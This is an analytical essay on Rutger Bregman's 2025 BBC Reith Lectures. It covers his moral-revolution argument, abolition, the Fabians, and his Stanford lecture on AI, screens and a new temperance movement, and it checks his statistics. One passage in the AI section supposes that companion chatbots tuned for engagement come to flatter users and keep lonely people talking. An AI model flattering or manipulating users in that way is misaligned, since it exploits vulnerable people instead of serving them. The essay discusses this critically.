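# Rutger Bregman's 2025 BBC Reith Lectures and what they said about AI and Silicon Valley

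## What were the 2025 Reith Lectures, and what is their argument?

The Reith Lectures are a series of radio talks that the BBC commissions each year from an invited thinker. They are named after John Reith, the BBC's first director-general. The philosopher Bertrand Russell gave the first lectures in 1948, and later lecturers include the physicists Robert Oppenheimer and Stephen Hawking. The lecturer speaks to an audience and then answers its questions, and the BBC broadcasts both.

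Rutger Bregman, the 2025 lecturer, is a Dutch historian, born in 1988, who gave up on an academic career to become a journalist and then wrote bestselling books. They have sold about 2.5 million copies, according to his website's biography, *Rutger Bregman is Historian and Author of 3 best sellers*. *Utopia for Realists* argues for a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone, without conditions), a fifteen-hour working week and open borders. *Humankind* argues that people are cooperative by nature, and *Moral Ambition* urges talented people not to waste themselves on careers that do no good. Many people know him from the 2019 World Economic Forum at Davos. According to the Lowy Institute, he told the rich and powerful there that a meeting that didn't discuss tax avoidance was like a firefighters' conference where nobody was allowed to mention water.

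Radio 4 aired Bregman's four lectures, titled *Moral Revolution*, on successive Tuesdays. He gave the first, "A Time of Monsters", in the Radio Theatre at Broadcasting House in London, and it aired on 25 November 2025. The Spectator's *Inside the BBC’s Trump-bashing Reith Lecture* (2025) is an unsympathetic guest's account of that evening. "How to Start a Moral Revolution", from Liverpool, followed on 2 December, and "A Conspiracy of Decency" on 9 December. The last lecture, "Fighting for Humanity in the Age of the Machine", aired on 16 December, but Bregman had delivered it on 11 November at Stanford's business school in California, according to Stanford CASI's *2025 BBC Reith Lecture* (2025).

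### A Time of Monsters

Bregman, a preacher's son, structures the series like a sermon, moving from misery to redemption to gratitude. The opening lecture is mostly about misery. In the printed version, *Morálna revolúcia* (2026), he takes the lecture's title from a line he credits to Antonio Gramsci, the Italian philosopher whom Mussolini's regime jailed: the old world is dying, the new one is struggling to be born, and this is the time of monsters.

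Bregman accuses today's leaders of "Immorality and Unseriousness," as quoted in Bella Caledonia's *What history teaches us about our future* (2025). He argues that public life now rewards these faults, so they aren't accidents of character. In what he calls the survival of the shameless, the people with the fewest scruples beat the most capable. His clearest example is the United States, where he says one side's establishment propped up an old man in plain mental decline and the other side put a convicted reality-television star in power. The BBC cut one sentence about Donald Trump from the broadcast.

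Bregman says he is interested in the contest between courage and cowardice, not the one between left and right. He calls the right shamelessly corrupt and liberals cowardly. Dozens of corporations, broadcasters, universities and museums, he says, submitted to the new administration, and some of the most prestigious law firms hurried to pledge loyalty. Those firms had already spent years defending Wall Street criminals, tobacco companies and businesses that profited from the opioid crisis, so he thinks their pledges reflected their principles rather than betrayed them.

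Bregman supports his diagnosis with two historical comparisons. He likens America to Rome as the historian Edward Gibbon described it, with politicians who preferred theatre to government. He likens Europe to Venice, and says European elites have become irrelevant on top of their other faults. The Venetian comparison is more useful because it explains how an elite goes bad. Venice grew rich under fairly open rules that let merchants rise on merit. In 1297 its Great Council closed its ranks and membership became hereditary. The families on the inside kept newcomers out, rewrote the rules to protect their wealth and lived off trade monopolies, and over time their sons stopped wanting to be merchants or admirals. But this decline was very slow. The republic lasted another five hundred years, until Napoleon ended it in 1797, so the comparison is a poor guide to how much trouble Europe is in now.

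Bregman sees a modern counterpart to those idle sons in the graduates who go into consultancy, finance or corporate law, which a friend of his calls the Bermuda triangle of talent. He says teenagers write beautiful application essays about climate change and world hunger, but a few years later most of them head for firms like McKinsey, Goldman Sachs or Kirkland & Ellis. By his figures, about 40 percent of Harvard's graduates go into these three fields, and more than 60 percent if the big technology companies are included. He rejects the idea that business has since reformed itself, pointing out that the tobacco company Philip Morris has an excellent score for environmental and social responsibility.

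To show that values have changed, Bregman cites a survey of American first-year students that has run since the 1960s. Half a century ago, 80 to 90 percent of them named a meaningful philosophy of life among their most important goals, and about 50 percent named making a lot of money. Today the two figures have swapped places. Bregman concludes, hopefully, that greed on this scale comes from culture rather than human nature, and that culture can change back. He may be right, but the survey fits his main charge badly. The students who put philosophy first fifty years ago are now around seventy, the same generation as many of the leaders he criticizes. If high-minded freshmen grew into a shameless elite, then what eighteen-year-olds say about their goals can't explain much, and the explanation has to lie in the institutions that promoted some of them over others, which would be closer to his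 story about Venice than to his moral appeal.

His remedy is a moral revolution, by which he means a rapid change in what a society finds acceptable, started by a small organised group. It depends on moral ambition, meaning that people devote their talent and careers to the largest problems instead of to status or pay. He admits that the underlying idea, that power exists to do good, sounds "almost laughable in today's climate", according to the BBC transcripts quoted in *Reith Lectures 2025*, a thread on the Ship of Fools discussion forum.

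The London audience pressed Bregman on where the morality would come from. Theresa Villiers, a former Conservative minister, asked whether duty, patriotism and Christianity would play a part, as they had in earlier movements. Bregman said they absolutely would, then criticized his own side, the left. He said it had become too focused on moral purity and would only work with people who agreed with it on a whole list of causes, when politics is about building coalitions and gaining power.

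Nizi Hassaid asked a harder question. Bregman had brought up the overturning of Roe v. Wade, the Supreme Court ruling that protected abortion rights in the United States. Hassaid said that the Republicans who brought it down were also acting on moral conviction, and that some of them would call the result a moral revolution. If there is no objective morality, what justifies Bregman's? Bregman answered with an argument from *Humankind*, that over thousands of years the friendliest people cooperated best and had the most children, which gave us our wish to protect the weak and recognise everyone's dignity. This might explain why humans have moral feelings, but it doesn't settle which side is right when two groups with the same evolved feelings disagree about who the weak are. That disagreement is more or less the whole dispute over abortion. Bregman never really answers Hassaid's question,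 and it comes up again with some force in "A Conspiracy of Decency".

### How to Start a Moral Revolution

The Liverpool lecture moves on to redemption and is nearly all about British abolitionism. In *Radio review*, Lynch (2025) identifies a paradox as central to the talk, which is that Britain built one of history's most sophisticated slave-trading systems and then played the pivotal part in abolishing it.

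The historian James Walvin (2008) writes in *Slavery, the Slave Trade and the Churches* that few people in Britain spoke against the slave trade in 1707, but by 1807 most agreed that it was an outrage. Bregman dates the start of the campaign to 22 May 1787, when twelve men met in a London print shop at 2 George Yard and founded the Society for the Abolition of the Slave Trade. They decided to campaign against the trade in people first and leave slavery itself for later. Thomas Clarkson, one of the twelve, went from port to port collecting evidence, which the society printed. Supporters around the country gathered petitions and gave up slave-grown sugar, and William Wilberforce took the cause into the House of Commons, where it lost repeatedly. Parliament banned the British trade in 1807, twenty years after the society was founded, and passed its act against slavery in 1833, twenty-six years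 after that.

Bregman attributes the movement's success mostly to the kind of people involved. Ten of the twelve founders were entrepreneurs, whereas writers and intellectuals led the French movement, and he thinks businessmen knew how to build an organisation and make it grow. According to his website, that figure inspired the School for Moral Ambition, the non-profit he co-founded in 2024 with a designer, a consultant, an entrepreneur and a banker. He also has a low opinion of mass protest. In Novara Media's *How to Be a Morally Effective Person* (2025), he argues that the past 25 years brought some of the biggest protests in history, yet wars broke out and inequality widened. He now counts his own performance at Davos among the methods that failed.

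But nine of the twelve founders were also Quakers. Walvin notes that Quakers led the Christian opposition to the slave trade at a time when the Church of England was directly involved in slavery. English law barred Quakers from public office and university degrees, which pushed many of the most able into business. So there may have been many entrepreneurs among the founders because there were many Quakers. If so, an existing religious network, with its own meetings, money and habits of dissent, explains as much as commercial skill does, and a school that recruits consultants and bankers is copying the wrong feature.

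Vanity is a good enough motive for Bregman. Lynch found it refreshing that he accepts virtue-signalling as long as virtuous action follows. Allowing for vanity also fills a gap in his argument, because it explains how a cause grows from twelve believers to thousands of people who mainly want to be seen on the right side. Bregman also thinks timing matters. "The iron of history is softest when the centre is weakest," he says, and he compares today's cynicism with the mood at the end of the First World War. He thinks the present moment could lead to moral reform or to authoritarian rule.

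Historians of abolition would give timing a much bigger role. Christopher Leslie Brown, whose book is discussed in the Revolution 250 Podcast's *Moral Capital*, asks why antislavery movements appeared on both sides of the Atlantic around the time of the American Revolution. Part of his answer is that the conflict forced people to argue about power and justice, and abolition offered Britons a way to restore their moral standing. Brown's account fits Bregman's line about soft iron, but it gives his twelve men less credit, because the war had already made Britons more open to their cause.

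The story that a few determined Englishmen changed everything was partly written by those men themselves. In Gresham College's *How to Place Slavery into British Identity*, the historian William Pettigrew describes the abolitionists, Clarkson chief among them, as master propagandists who began writing their own history almost as soon as the 1807 act had passed. They deliberately tied abolition to Britishness to win a national following.

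Bregman's account of abolition leaves out many people. Afua Hirsch (2020), in *The myth of Britain's 'clean break' with slavery*, describes the 1833 act as a hard-won victory led by black campaigners. A contributor to *Reith Lectures 2025* noticed that Bregman didn't mention the Haitian Revolution until the audience began asking questions, and found that his narrative resembled what critics call a white-saviour story. Tayo Aluko, a Nigerian who has lived in Liverpool for many years, made a similar criticism to Bregman in person, saying that none of the abolitionists in the lecture were black. Bregman named Olaudah Equiano, the formerly enslaved writer who befriended Clarkson and whose memoir became a bestseller. He also credited the revolts in Jamaica and Haiti with putting heavy pressure on the system. He said that enslaved people always resisted, and that there was a revolt on one voyage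 in ten, but that for centuries they couldn't overthrow so total a system, which is why ending it took privileged people as well.

This account is better than the lecture's, but it still doesn't fit Haiti, where enslaved people overthrew slavery by force and had founded an independent state by 1804, three years before Parliament banned the slave trade.

Diana Jeater, a professor of African history at Liverpool and herself a Quaker, then questioned Bregman's apparent view that resistance born of desperation doesn't count as morality, which would make morality something only the privileged can have. He denied it, saying that what he found special was a first movement for the rights of *others*. She asked again whether the rebels were moral, and he replied, "Obviously, yes." Abolitionism is still a good example of unselfish politics after that answer, but it is harder to use as proof that a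 small, well-placed group brings a system down, since he has now agreed that other people were helping to bring it down too.

Among the lecture's other heroes, Elizabeth Fry, who campaigned for prison reform, and Emmeline Pankhurst, who campaigned for women's votes, both championed minority causes that later became common sense. Norman Borlaug, an American agronomist, saved a great many people from hunger by breeding high-yielding wheat, but hardly anyone had to change their mind about whether famine was acceptable. He is an excellent example of moral ambition, but apparently not of moral revolution.

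### A Conspiracy of Decency

A small group that wants to change a society needs to know what kind of society it wants, and Bregman compares two groups that spent decades preparing. The Fabian Society, a socialist think tank founded in 1884 whose leading members later included Sidney and Beatrice Webb, wanted to reach socialism gradually, through the state. The neoliberals gathered around the economists Friedrich Hayek and Milton Friedman after the Second World War to reduce the state's role.

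Bregman has admired the neoliberals' persistence for years, though not their conclusions. In his review *Utopia for Realists and How We Can Get There*, the geographer Danny Dorling says Bregman's earlier book ends with Hayek's circle travelling to the Swiss village of Mont Pèlerin in April 1947 and planning for a quarter of a century, until the oil crisis of 1973 gave their ideas an opening. Dorling adds that this is Friedman's own account, so, like Clarkson's, it comes from the winning side.

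Lawrence Goldman makes the sharpest attack on the lectures as history in *Moral and Historical Confusion at the BBC*, first published in The Spectator as *The Reith lectures are a new low in BBC history* (2025). Goldman approved of the lecture on slavery. His objections begin with Bregman's account of the Fabians. Bregman called the eight-hour day, votes for women and public education "utterly fringe" ideas when the Fabian Society took them up. Goldman replies that all three had entered public debate in the 1860s and 1870s: schooling was compulsory soon after 1880, Parliament had already voted down attempts to enfranchise women, and Tyneside engineers won an eight-hour day in 1871.

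He is right about the schools, and a measure that has reached a vote in Parliament is hardly fringe, even if it loses. But he makes a mistake of his own about working hours. The Tyneside strike of 1871 won a nine-hour day, and the demand for eight hours only gathered force in Britain in the later 1880s, when the Fabians were already active. Bregman can still make the smaller claim that the Fabians may have helped turn existing ideas into policy, but not that they invented those ideas while everyone else laughed.

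Goldman's next objection is about decency. H. G. Wells and George Bernard Shaw, whom Bregman mentions, were enthusiastic eugenicists, as were the Webbs and many other Fabians. In 1935, after visiting the Soviet Union, the Webbs published *Soviet Communism: A New Civilisation*, an admiring book about Stalin's state at a time of starvation and purges. If anything, this history shows that patient idea-building works for anyone, which Bregman half concedes by taking lessons from Hayek. But he is asking for a *moral* revolution, and this clever, hard-working, public-spirited group got some of the largest moral questions of its century badly wrong. Their example raises Hassaid's question again, because a movement can be serious and determined without knowing which goals to pursue.

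Goldman's deepest objection comes from R. H. Tawney, the Christian socialist whose biography he has written. Tawney wrote in his notebook in 1912 that the Fabians seemed to think they could trick statesmen into good policy without changing their principles, and objected that "no amount of cleverness will get figs off thistles." Goldman concludes that if Bregman wants a change of heart, he should look to the ethical socialism of John Ruskin, William Morris and Tawney rather than to the Fabians, an elite that meant to reform people whether they liked it or not.

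Tawney's complaint is fair, but it is less conclusive than Goldman suggests. The abolitionists worked to change public feeling and Parliament at the same time, and it's hard to say which changed first. Laws also influence people's principles, since those who grow up with free schools tend to think children are owed them. Bregman could reasonably say that institutions and principles shape each other. He would still need to explain how a small group that starts with institutions stays answerable to everybody else, and the Fabians are about the worst example of that he could have chosen.

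Bregman calls his programme a realist utopia. It includes a universal basic income, fairer taxation and regulation of technology, and much of it goes back to his book *Utopia for Realists*. In defence of the programme, he writes on his Substack newsletter that "every milestone of civilization was once dismissed as a utopian fantasy," and gives abolition, women's suffrage and the eight-hour day as examples. He is right that sounding utopian is no argument against a proposal. But people also dismissed plenty of bad ideas as fantasies, and were right to. His examples can't show whether a basic income is affordable or would do what he hopes, which depends on evidence about basic incomes.

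## What did Bregman say about AI and Silicon Valley?

Bregman kept most of his remarks on technology for the last lecture, "Fighting for Humanity in the Age of the Machine", which he gave at Stanford. Anita Anand, the BBC's host, told the audience that he had spent the earlier talks on political elites and would now turn to Big Tech, the largest technology companies. She asked whether those companies threaten the essence of what it means to be human. Bregman mentioned extinction but said far more about loneliness, addiction and corporate power. Anand's question therefore describes the lecture better than the BBC's billing, which promised a warning about existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects.

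### Five questions from religion

A good part of the lecture is autobiography. According to the Corporations and Society Initiative's *Rutger Bregman on Fighting For Humanity In the Age of the Machine*, Bregman decided at fifteen, while sitting at a Pentium 4 computer, that free will couldn't exist, because genes, upbringing and circumstance settle every choice a person makes. At eighteen he discovered Darwin and couldn't reconcile millions of years of suffering with the purposeful story he had grown up with. One morning he woke up without his faith, which he said felt like "falling out of a story" rather than liberation.

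At Utrecht University, the philosopher Herman Philipse challenged Bregman to choose an intellectual hero. He chose Bertrand Russell, who had struggled with the same doubts and emerged committed to honesty and compassion. Russell had opposed the First World War and later campaigned against nuclear weapons. Bregman had never heard of the Reith Lectures when the BBC invited him, and he was surprised to learn that Russell had given the first ones, three years after the atomic bomb showed that humanity could destroy itself. Bregman thinks we have reached a similar moment, with wars breaking out, democracy faltering and a new technology threatening our existence. He said that, for the first time, people are building machines that may equal or surpass human intelligence.

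He then took five questions that religions try to answer and looked for answers in history. His answer to "Who are we?" repeats the argument of *Humankind* that cooperation is our great advantage. This explains why he takes isolation so seriously. If he is right, a product that keeps people apart does more harm than wasting their time.

Bregman begins his answer to "Where did we come from?" with hunter-gatherers, who in his account lived as equals and left little evidence of warfare. Farming then brought hierarchy, conflict and oppression, and the scientist and historian Jared Diamond called it "the worst mistake in the history of the human race". Industry eventually lifted people out of subsistence but also left "apes with godlike powers" reshaping the planet.

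Bregman raises AI under his next question, "Where are we going?", because he fears it may be another mistake like farming. He could have taken the comparison further. On one common account, farming spread because farmers could feed more people and push the foragers out, so each group had a reason to take it up even if everyone ended up worse off. AI companies may be in a similar position, since any company that slows down can expect its rivals to carry on. But farming made many lives worse and put some people in charge of others without threatening to wipe out the species, so the comparison supports a fear of misery and concentrated power better than a fear of extinction.

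Bregman answers "How should we live?" with the history of the temperance movement, the mass campaign against alcohol. His answer to "What is sacred?" is a list that includes love, friendship, knowledge, art, nature and attention. Attention is the unusual item, and it's there because technology companies make money from it. If attention is sacred, selling it to advertisers is a more serious wrong than annoying customers.

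Bregman has a two-part rule in place of religion. We should see the histories that shaped other people and respond with understanding, while recognising that we ourselves can act and are responsible for acting. This is a neat way to live with the problem he found at fifteen, though it doesn't solve it. It also fits his view of addiction, since he can sympathise with people who can't put their phones down and still ask them to join a movement. It's less clear how the rule applies to the companies' engineers and executives. They are products of their circumstances too, but he mostly treats them as people who should know better.

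### Alien minds and lonely teenagers

Bregman turned the lecture's section on technology into a newspaper article. The Observer printed it as *We need a new temperance movement to beat our addiction to screens* (2025), two days before Radio 4 aired the first lecture, and New Zealand's Otago Daily Times ran it as *Tempering the power of the machine*.

Bregman says that the heads of the big technology companies are racing to create "alien minds", systems that we don't understand and may not be able to control. He says people summon these minds more than they design them. The image is more accurate than it sounds, because engineers don't write the rules by which a large AI model produces its answers. They set up a network with billions of adjustable numbers, let a computer adjust those numbers until the model does better on a vast amount of data, and then test the result. So a company can build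 a very capable system while only partly understanding how it works.

But a system that nobody fully understands isn't necessarily dangerous, and Bregman doesn't explain why one might act against the people running it, or why they couldn't then correct it or switch it off. He also gives no reason why the companies can't agree to go slower. Instead he asks what AI will do to our humanity, and moves straight on to what phones have already done to teenagers. Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who gave the 2021 Reith Lectures, "Living with Artificial Intelligence", treats control as a design problem. In the World Economic Forum's *The promises and perils of AI*, he discusses why machines that overtake humans would force us to rethink our algorithms.

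Bregman says much more about the harm that technology companies have already done, in what he calls the first wave of Big Tech. He says that literacy and numeracy are falling, that depression, anxiety and suicide attempts are rising among teenagers, and that people are spending less time together in person. The statistic he finds bleakest is that American teenagers spend 70 percent less time at parties than teenagers did in 2003. He says social media has harmed adults too, by bringing them isolation and outrage instead of the promised connection.

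He explains some of these harms more fully than others. His reasoning about loneliness is easy to follow, since people can't spend the same hours indoors with a screen and with friends. He explains outrage by saying that the platforms reward whoever is loudest, angriest and most extreme. At Stanford he connected this with "the survival of the shameless" from the first lecture. This is one of the better links in the series, because in London he blamed a culture that rewards shameless leaders, and at Stanford he named an industry that helps to reward them. The industry can't be the whole explanation for such leaders, though, since his own example of a decaying elite was medieval Venice. For the fall in literacy and numeracy he offers no mechanism, only the fact that it happened in the same years.

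Bregman says teenagers are losing flirting, dancing, drinking together and making up after fights. Drinking is a strange thing to mourn in an article that presents the temperance movement as a model a few paragraphs later, but the two points don't contradict each other, because he misses the company and not the alcohol.

### From attention to affection

Bregman argues that the first wave of technology captured people's attention and that the next will target their affection. His examples are AI companions, chatbots that act as a friend or lover and tell users exactly what they want to hear, and AI-generated pornography, which is tailored to each viewer, available on demand and increasingly interactive. He compares both to junk food, and suggests that AI could do to relationships what junk food does to nourishment.

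The argument depends mainly on the comparison with junk food. Factory-made food can satisfy an appetite better than an ordinary meal does, while leaving out much of the nourishment the appetite was for. In the same way, an AI companion that never gets bored, tired or offended could satisfy the wish for company without giving anyone practice at living with other people. Someone who gets used to it may find real friends hard work.

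Bregman goes further and says that these systems will reshape our desires as well as exploit them, so that companies end up optimising love, curiosity and empathy for profit. He doesn't explain how, but it could plausibly happen. A company that adjusts its AI companion according to how long people stay, or how highly they rate a conversation, will tend to end up with one that flatters them, and people who hear nothing but agreement may come to expect it. Bregman states the outcome as though it were settled, but we would need evidence to know whether it happens to most users, a small lonely minority or hardly anybody.

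Bregman ends the passage by saying that we risk losing control of ourselves, and not just of our machines, which moves the article from AI safety to addiction. But he uses "control" in two senses. People lose control of a machine when it does things its makers didn't want and can't prevent. An AI companion that keeps a lonely man talking until three in the morning may be doing what its makers wanted. In that case the company still controls the machine, and the problem is how it uses that control.

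The two dangers also need different remedies, though Bregman seems to care about both. An age limit or tax on companion apps wouldn't stop a laboratory from training a dangerous system that it never sells to the public, and a ban on building more powerful models wouldn't change today's apps.

### Temperance as the model

Bregman counts temperance as a third great moral revolution of the nineteenth century, alongside the fight against slavery and the struggle for women's rights. He says everyone knows about the other two, but he thinks few people remember that temperance was one as well, or that many of the same activists worked for it.

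In Bregman's account, alcohol was a social catastrophe across Europe and North America, and the industry that sold it had almost no rules. It didn't have to print warning labels or observe age limits, and it could advertise as it liked. Drinkers spent their wages at the taverns on every corner, and their families lived with violence and neglect.

Bregman is most interested in how the campaigners thought about freedom. He says they saw addiction as the point at which a person loses the power to choose. If that's right, limiting the sale of alcohol protects people's freedom, even though it removes an option. This matters to his argument because the obvious objection to restricting phones or apps is that adults can decide for themselves. He can answer that companies have built these products so that people can't.

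He describes the movement as broad, democratic and bipartisan, led by women, workers, teachers and preachers. Its members wanted higher taxes on alcohol and stricter licensing. Some wanted to prohibit alcohol altogether, and in the United States they achieved this through a constitutional amendment.

Bregman says that today's addiction industry sells apps and algorithms instead of wine and whisky, and that we should think of Big Tech as we think of big alcohol and big tobacco. He accuses many of our brightest minds of building "a single great Moloch", after the god in the Hebrew Bible to whom people sacrificed their children, and he fears that AI will make this attention-hijacking machine far stronger. Writers on AI often use "Moloch" to mean a competition that is ruining all the competitors but that none of them can risk leaving. Bregman lacks an explanation of the AI race, and this other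 meaning would have given him one.

Bregman then warns Silicon Valley, "you're awakening a dragon." He says public anger could grow into a movement as fierce and unstoppable as temperance was, and he sees the campaign to ban phones in schools as its beginning. In polls across the West, people expect AI to make almost everything they care about worse, and they favor more regulation by three to one.

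It's hard to tell whether Bregman wants a new temperance movement. The Observer's headline says we need one. He asks what a "measured response" would look like, but his example is a movement that got alcohol banned nationwide. His last sentence advises anyone who would rather not provoke something so drastic to learn from the past. Herald Scotland's *New 'Temperance Movement' is needed to tame the social evil* (2025) shows the same uncertainty, first calling temperance Bregman's solution and then correcting this to a prediction.

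If Bregman is making a prediction, his message is for the companies, which would be sensible to accept moderate rules before they get severe ones. But if he is calling for a movement, he owes citizens an account of what to demand. The temperance campaigners demanded taxes, licences and bans. The only present-day measure Bregman names in the article is keeping phones out of schools, which has no obvious bearing on AI.

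Bregman also says that a small group of citizens could start the movement, as twelve men in a print shop did with abolition. But the abolitionists had to change the minds of a public that mostly accepted the slave trade. If people already want more regulation by three to one, as his polls suggest, much of the moral change has happened, and the remaining work is organising people to turn that opinion into law. A small group may be well suited to this, perhaps better than to changing a society's conscience, but that work would be ordinary politics more than a moral revolution in Bregman's sense.

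### How much of it is about extinction?

The newspaper article is about 860 words long. On a generous count, fewer than ninety of those words are about machines that people may not control and the race to build them, and the word "extinction" doesn't appear. Nearly all the rest is about screens, loneliness, companions, pornography and drink.

The full lecture gives the subject somewhat more weight. Bregman compares the present with the first years of the atomic bomb and tells his audience that Silicon Valley's companies are "summoning a godlike intelligence". Near the end, the Corporations and Society Initiative reports, he admits that our species is not certain to endure. He takes the danger seriously, but uses it mainly to show how much is at stake. When he discusses causes and remedies, he focuses on addiction.

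The broadcasters instead emphasised existential risks. When the Canadian broadcaster CBC aired the lecture again in January 2026, as *Why AI needs limits so humans can flourish*, it too told listeners that Bregman was warning about them. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Can AI Lead Us to the Good Life?* (2025), an interview published a week after the Stanford lecture, opens with expert predictions of mass job losses, new bioweapons and possibly extinction. Its introduction also suggests that AI has brought the fifteen-hour week and basic income of *Utopia for Realists* closer. Bregman mentions neither the bioweapons nor this hopeful possibility in the newspaper article.

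The campaign against nuclear weapons is a better historical model for the larger danger, and Bregman did mention it. He recalled that Bertrand Russell led mass protests against the nuclear arms race, and said that we may soon see mass resistance to the AI arms race. Those protesters were trying to stop governments from building something that could kill everyone, which is much closer to the fear of uncontrollable machines than the campaign against saloons was. But Bregman gave the nuclear protests only a sentence or so and built his case on temperance, perhaps because people can feel the effects of their phones but not yet those a superhuman machine might have.

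### Technology companies in the earlier lectures

In the first lecture, as Kemp retells it in *The BBC should stand up to Trump and his fascy bros*, Bregman described telling a technology billionaire that his attitudes resembled Mussolini's. The man replied, "Yes, I do think we need to get a little fascy." This shocking answer helps to explain why Bregman counts the technology companies among the threats to democracy, but one man's remark can't show how many of his peers agree with him. Bregman's Stanford argument doesn't depend on the remark, because a company run by convinced democrats could still make an addictive product.

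Bregman takes different positions on regulation across the lectures. In the first, he complains that there is too much of it, and AB magazine's *Historian Rutger Bregman says the brightest minds shouldn't waste their time* quotes his sarcastic slogan, "Regulate before you innovate." In the third, his realist utopia includes regulating technology. At Stanford, he cites the public's wish for more regulation as a sign that things are beginning to change.

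The two views are compatible. Governments may well burden small firms with paperwork while leaving the largest ones free to do as they please, and Bregman could say that he wants fewer rules for small firms and more for the largest. But he would then have to say which rules he means. He doesn't choose between licensing the most powerful AI models, taxing advertising that depends on people's attention and banning companion apps for children, which are very different policies with different opponents.

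He is more definite about what he wants from individuals. The BBC's description of the last lecture says he urges privileged people to do better in shaping the future, and he was speaking at a business school whose students will be able to choose among jobs in technology. In the Corporations and Society Initiative's *Power to Truth* conversation, he and the Stanford professor Anat Admati warn that innovation without moral ambition risks making harm worse. That would rule out building the next attention-hijacking app. It leaves open whether a student should refuse a job at an AI company or take it and try to make its systems safer, and people who worry about extinction disagree sharply over that choice.

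## Do the evidence and the temperance comparison hold up?

Bregman cites two statistics and a psychology study to support his account of what Big Tech has already done, and a poll result to support his warning to Silicon Valley. All four come from real research, but he overstates three of them a little and the one about Instagram quite a lot.

### Where the figures come from

The party figure comes from the American Time Use Survey, in which the US Bureau of Labor Statistics asks people to report everything they did the day before. *The Death of Partying*, by the former presidential candidate Andrew Yang, says the time people aged 15 to 24 spent attending or hosting parties fell 70 percent between 2003 and 2024. Bregman's "teenagers" therefore include many adults. Parties also take up very little of an average day, because hardly anyone goes to one on a given day. Truthdig's *Americans Don't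 Party Like They Used To* cites earlier data from the same survey, in which this age group's average on weekends and holidays fell from 15 minutes a day in 2003 to nine in 2014. A percentage change in such a small number can look dramatic.

A broader measure shows a smaller but still large fall. *Americans of all ages are spending less time socializing* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the time 15- to 24-year-olds spent socialising fell by about 40 percent over twenty years, from an hour a day to 35 minutes.

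The timing partly supports Bregman's view that screens are to blame. Marginal Revolution's *The End of Friday Nights with Friends* (2026) quotes a study of 243,095 people in the same survey, which found that Friday night used to be a high point for seeing friends but has looked like an ordinary weeknight since the mid-2010s. But by Truthdig's numbers, two-fifths of the party time had already gone by 2014. The Conversation's *America is becoming a nation of homebodies* traces the retreat indoors back to at least 2003, four years before the first iPhone, so phones may have sped up a change that something else started.

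Teenagers also drink much less than they used to. Axios' *Today's teens are a more sober, less social generation* (2026) reports that 41 percent of students in their last year of school had drunk alcohol in the past twelve months, down from 75 percent in 1997. Richard Miech, who leads the survey behind those figures, told Axios that drinking is very social, so the two declines may well be connected.

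Bregman claims that people spend more than 90 percent of their time on Instagram watching videos by people they don't know. He may have taken this from an essay by the journalist Derek Thompson about social media turning into television, which Belshaw summarises in *Immediacy, emotion, spectacle, brevity*. The data behind it come from Instagram's owner, Meta, which was fighting a US government claim that it monopolised the business of keeping up with friends online, so it had good reason to stress how little of that its users still do.

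According to the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), Americans spend 7 percent of their Instagram time on content from friends. The other 93 percent includes photos and posts from accounts they chose to follow, as well as strangers' videos. The court found only that most of the time goes to Reels, short videos by strangers that an algorithm selects. eMarketer's *Reels carries over half of all Instagram ad load* gives an outside estimate of 46 percent for Reels' share of time in 2025. About half is therefore a safer figure for time spent on strangers' videos than nine-tenths. The court also found that users now share things mainly by private message, so some of the connection Bregman misses has moved into group chats.

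Saifuddin Ahmed and Muhammad Masood published the psychology study in *Humanities and Social Sciences Communications*. Bregman wrongly says it appeared in *Nature*, which has the same publisher. *People high in psychopathy and low in cognitive ability* (Dolan, 2025) describes their survey of more than 8,000 people in the United States and seven Asian countries in June 2022. Participants filled in a short psychopathy questionnaire, took a vocabulary test as a stand-in for intelligence, and reported how often they had done six kinds of political activity online. In every country, people with higher psychopathy scores were more active, and so were people with lower vocabulary scores. But low vocabulary scores strengthened the link between psychopathy and activity in only about half of the countries. Bregman cites the study right after saying that platforms reward the loudest and most extreme,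 but it can't support that claim because the researchers measured who takes part, not how platforms treat them.

The three-to-one margin for more regulation almost certainly comes from the Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that works to raise public concern about AI. The press release for its report *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) contains the ratio, along with the finding that people expect AI to make almost everything they care about worse, which Bregman repeats nearly word for word. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) describes the survey, which covered about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland, sampled in June 2025 to represent each country. The ratio compares people who want more regulation with people who are satisfied with the current rules. It leaves out anyone who gave neither answer, so it doesn't mean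 that three-quarters of the public want more regulation.

Bregman's broad point still holds. *UK Compass*, a survey of 2,774 British adults, found that people preferred the pro-regulation side of four policy choices by between three to one and seven to one. OODA Loop's *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear* reports a Quinnipiac poll in which 74 percent of Americans said the government wasn't doing enough to regulate AI. But people can want regulation without hating the technology. Pew Research Center surveyed 25 countries in 2025 and found that in many of them the largest group was equally excited and concerned about AI.

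### Does social media make teenagers ill?

Teenagers' distress, which Bregman blames on Silicon Valley, has grown in the United States. In the government's survey of high-school students, the share reporting persistent sadness or hopelessness rose from 28 percent in 2011 to 40 percent in 2023.

Researchers disagree about the cause. In *The Anxious Generation* (2024), the psychologist Jonathan Haidt blames smartphones and social media for displacing play and sleep. He notes that the trouble began in several countries in the early 2010s, just as teenagers got these devices, and that it hit girls hardest. Candice Odgers, another psychologist, replied in a *Nature* review of the book that researchers looking for such large effects had mostly found small or mixed ones. She added that young people who are already struggling may turn to social media more. Survey results in *A Digital Divide in American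 Adolescence*, from the Survey Center on American Life, are consistent with both explanations, since girls who use social media more are less optimistic and less satisfied with school, while boys show no such pattern.

Experiments can help separate cause from effect. Hunt Allcott and colleagues, in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), paid American adults to leave Facebook for four weeks and found that they became slightly happier. Luca Braghieri and colleagues, in *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), studied Facebook's gradual spread across American colleges and found that students' mental health got worse once it arrived. This is decent evidence of some harm. But neither team studied younger teenagers on today's video apps, and one person's month away can't show what would happen if a whole school gave up its phones together, as Haidt wants. Bregman could fairly say that social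 media probably contributes to the rise, but he has no grounds for treating it as the established cause.

### What temperance achieved

The American campaign against alcohol took most of a century. Protestant ministers and laymen founded the American Temperance Society in Boston in 1826, and at first it mainly asked people to give up spirits. The Woman's Christian Temperance Union, founded in 1874, drew in women who couldn't vote and often had little legal protection from a drunken husband. It also campaigned for women's suffrage and labour reform. The Anti-Saloon League, which began in Ohio in 1893, campaigned only against alcohol. It told its supporters in the churches to back any candidate from either party who would vote against drink, even if the candidate drank.

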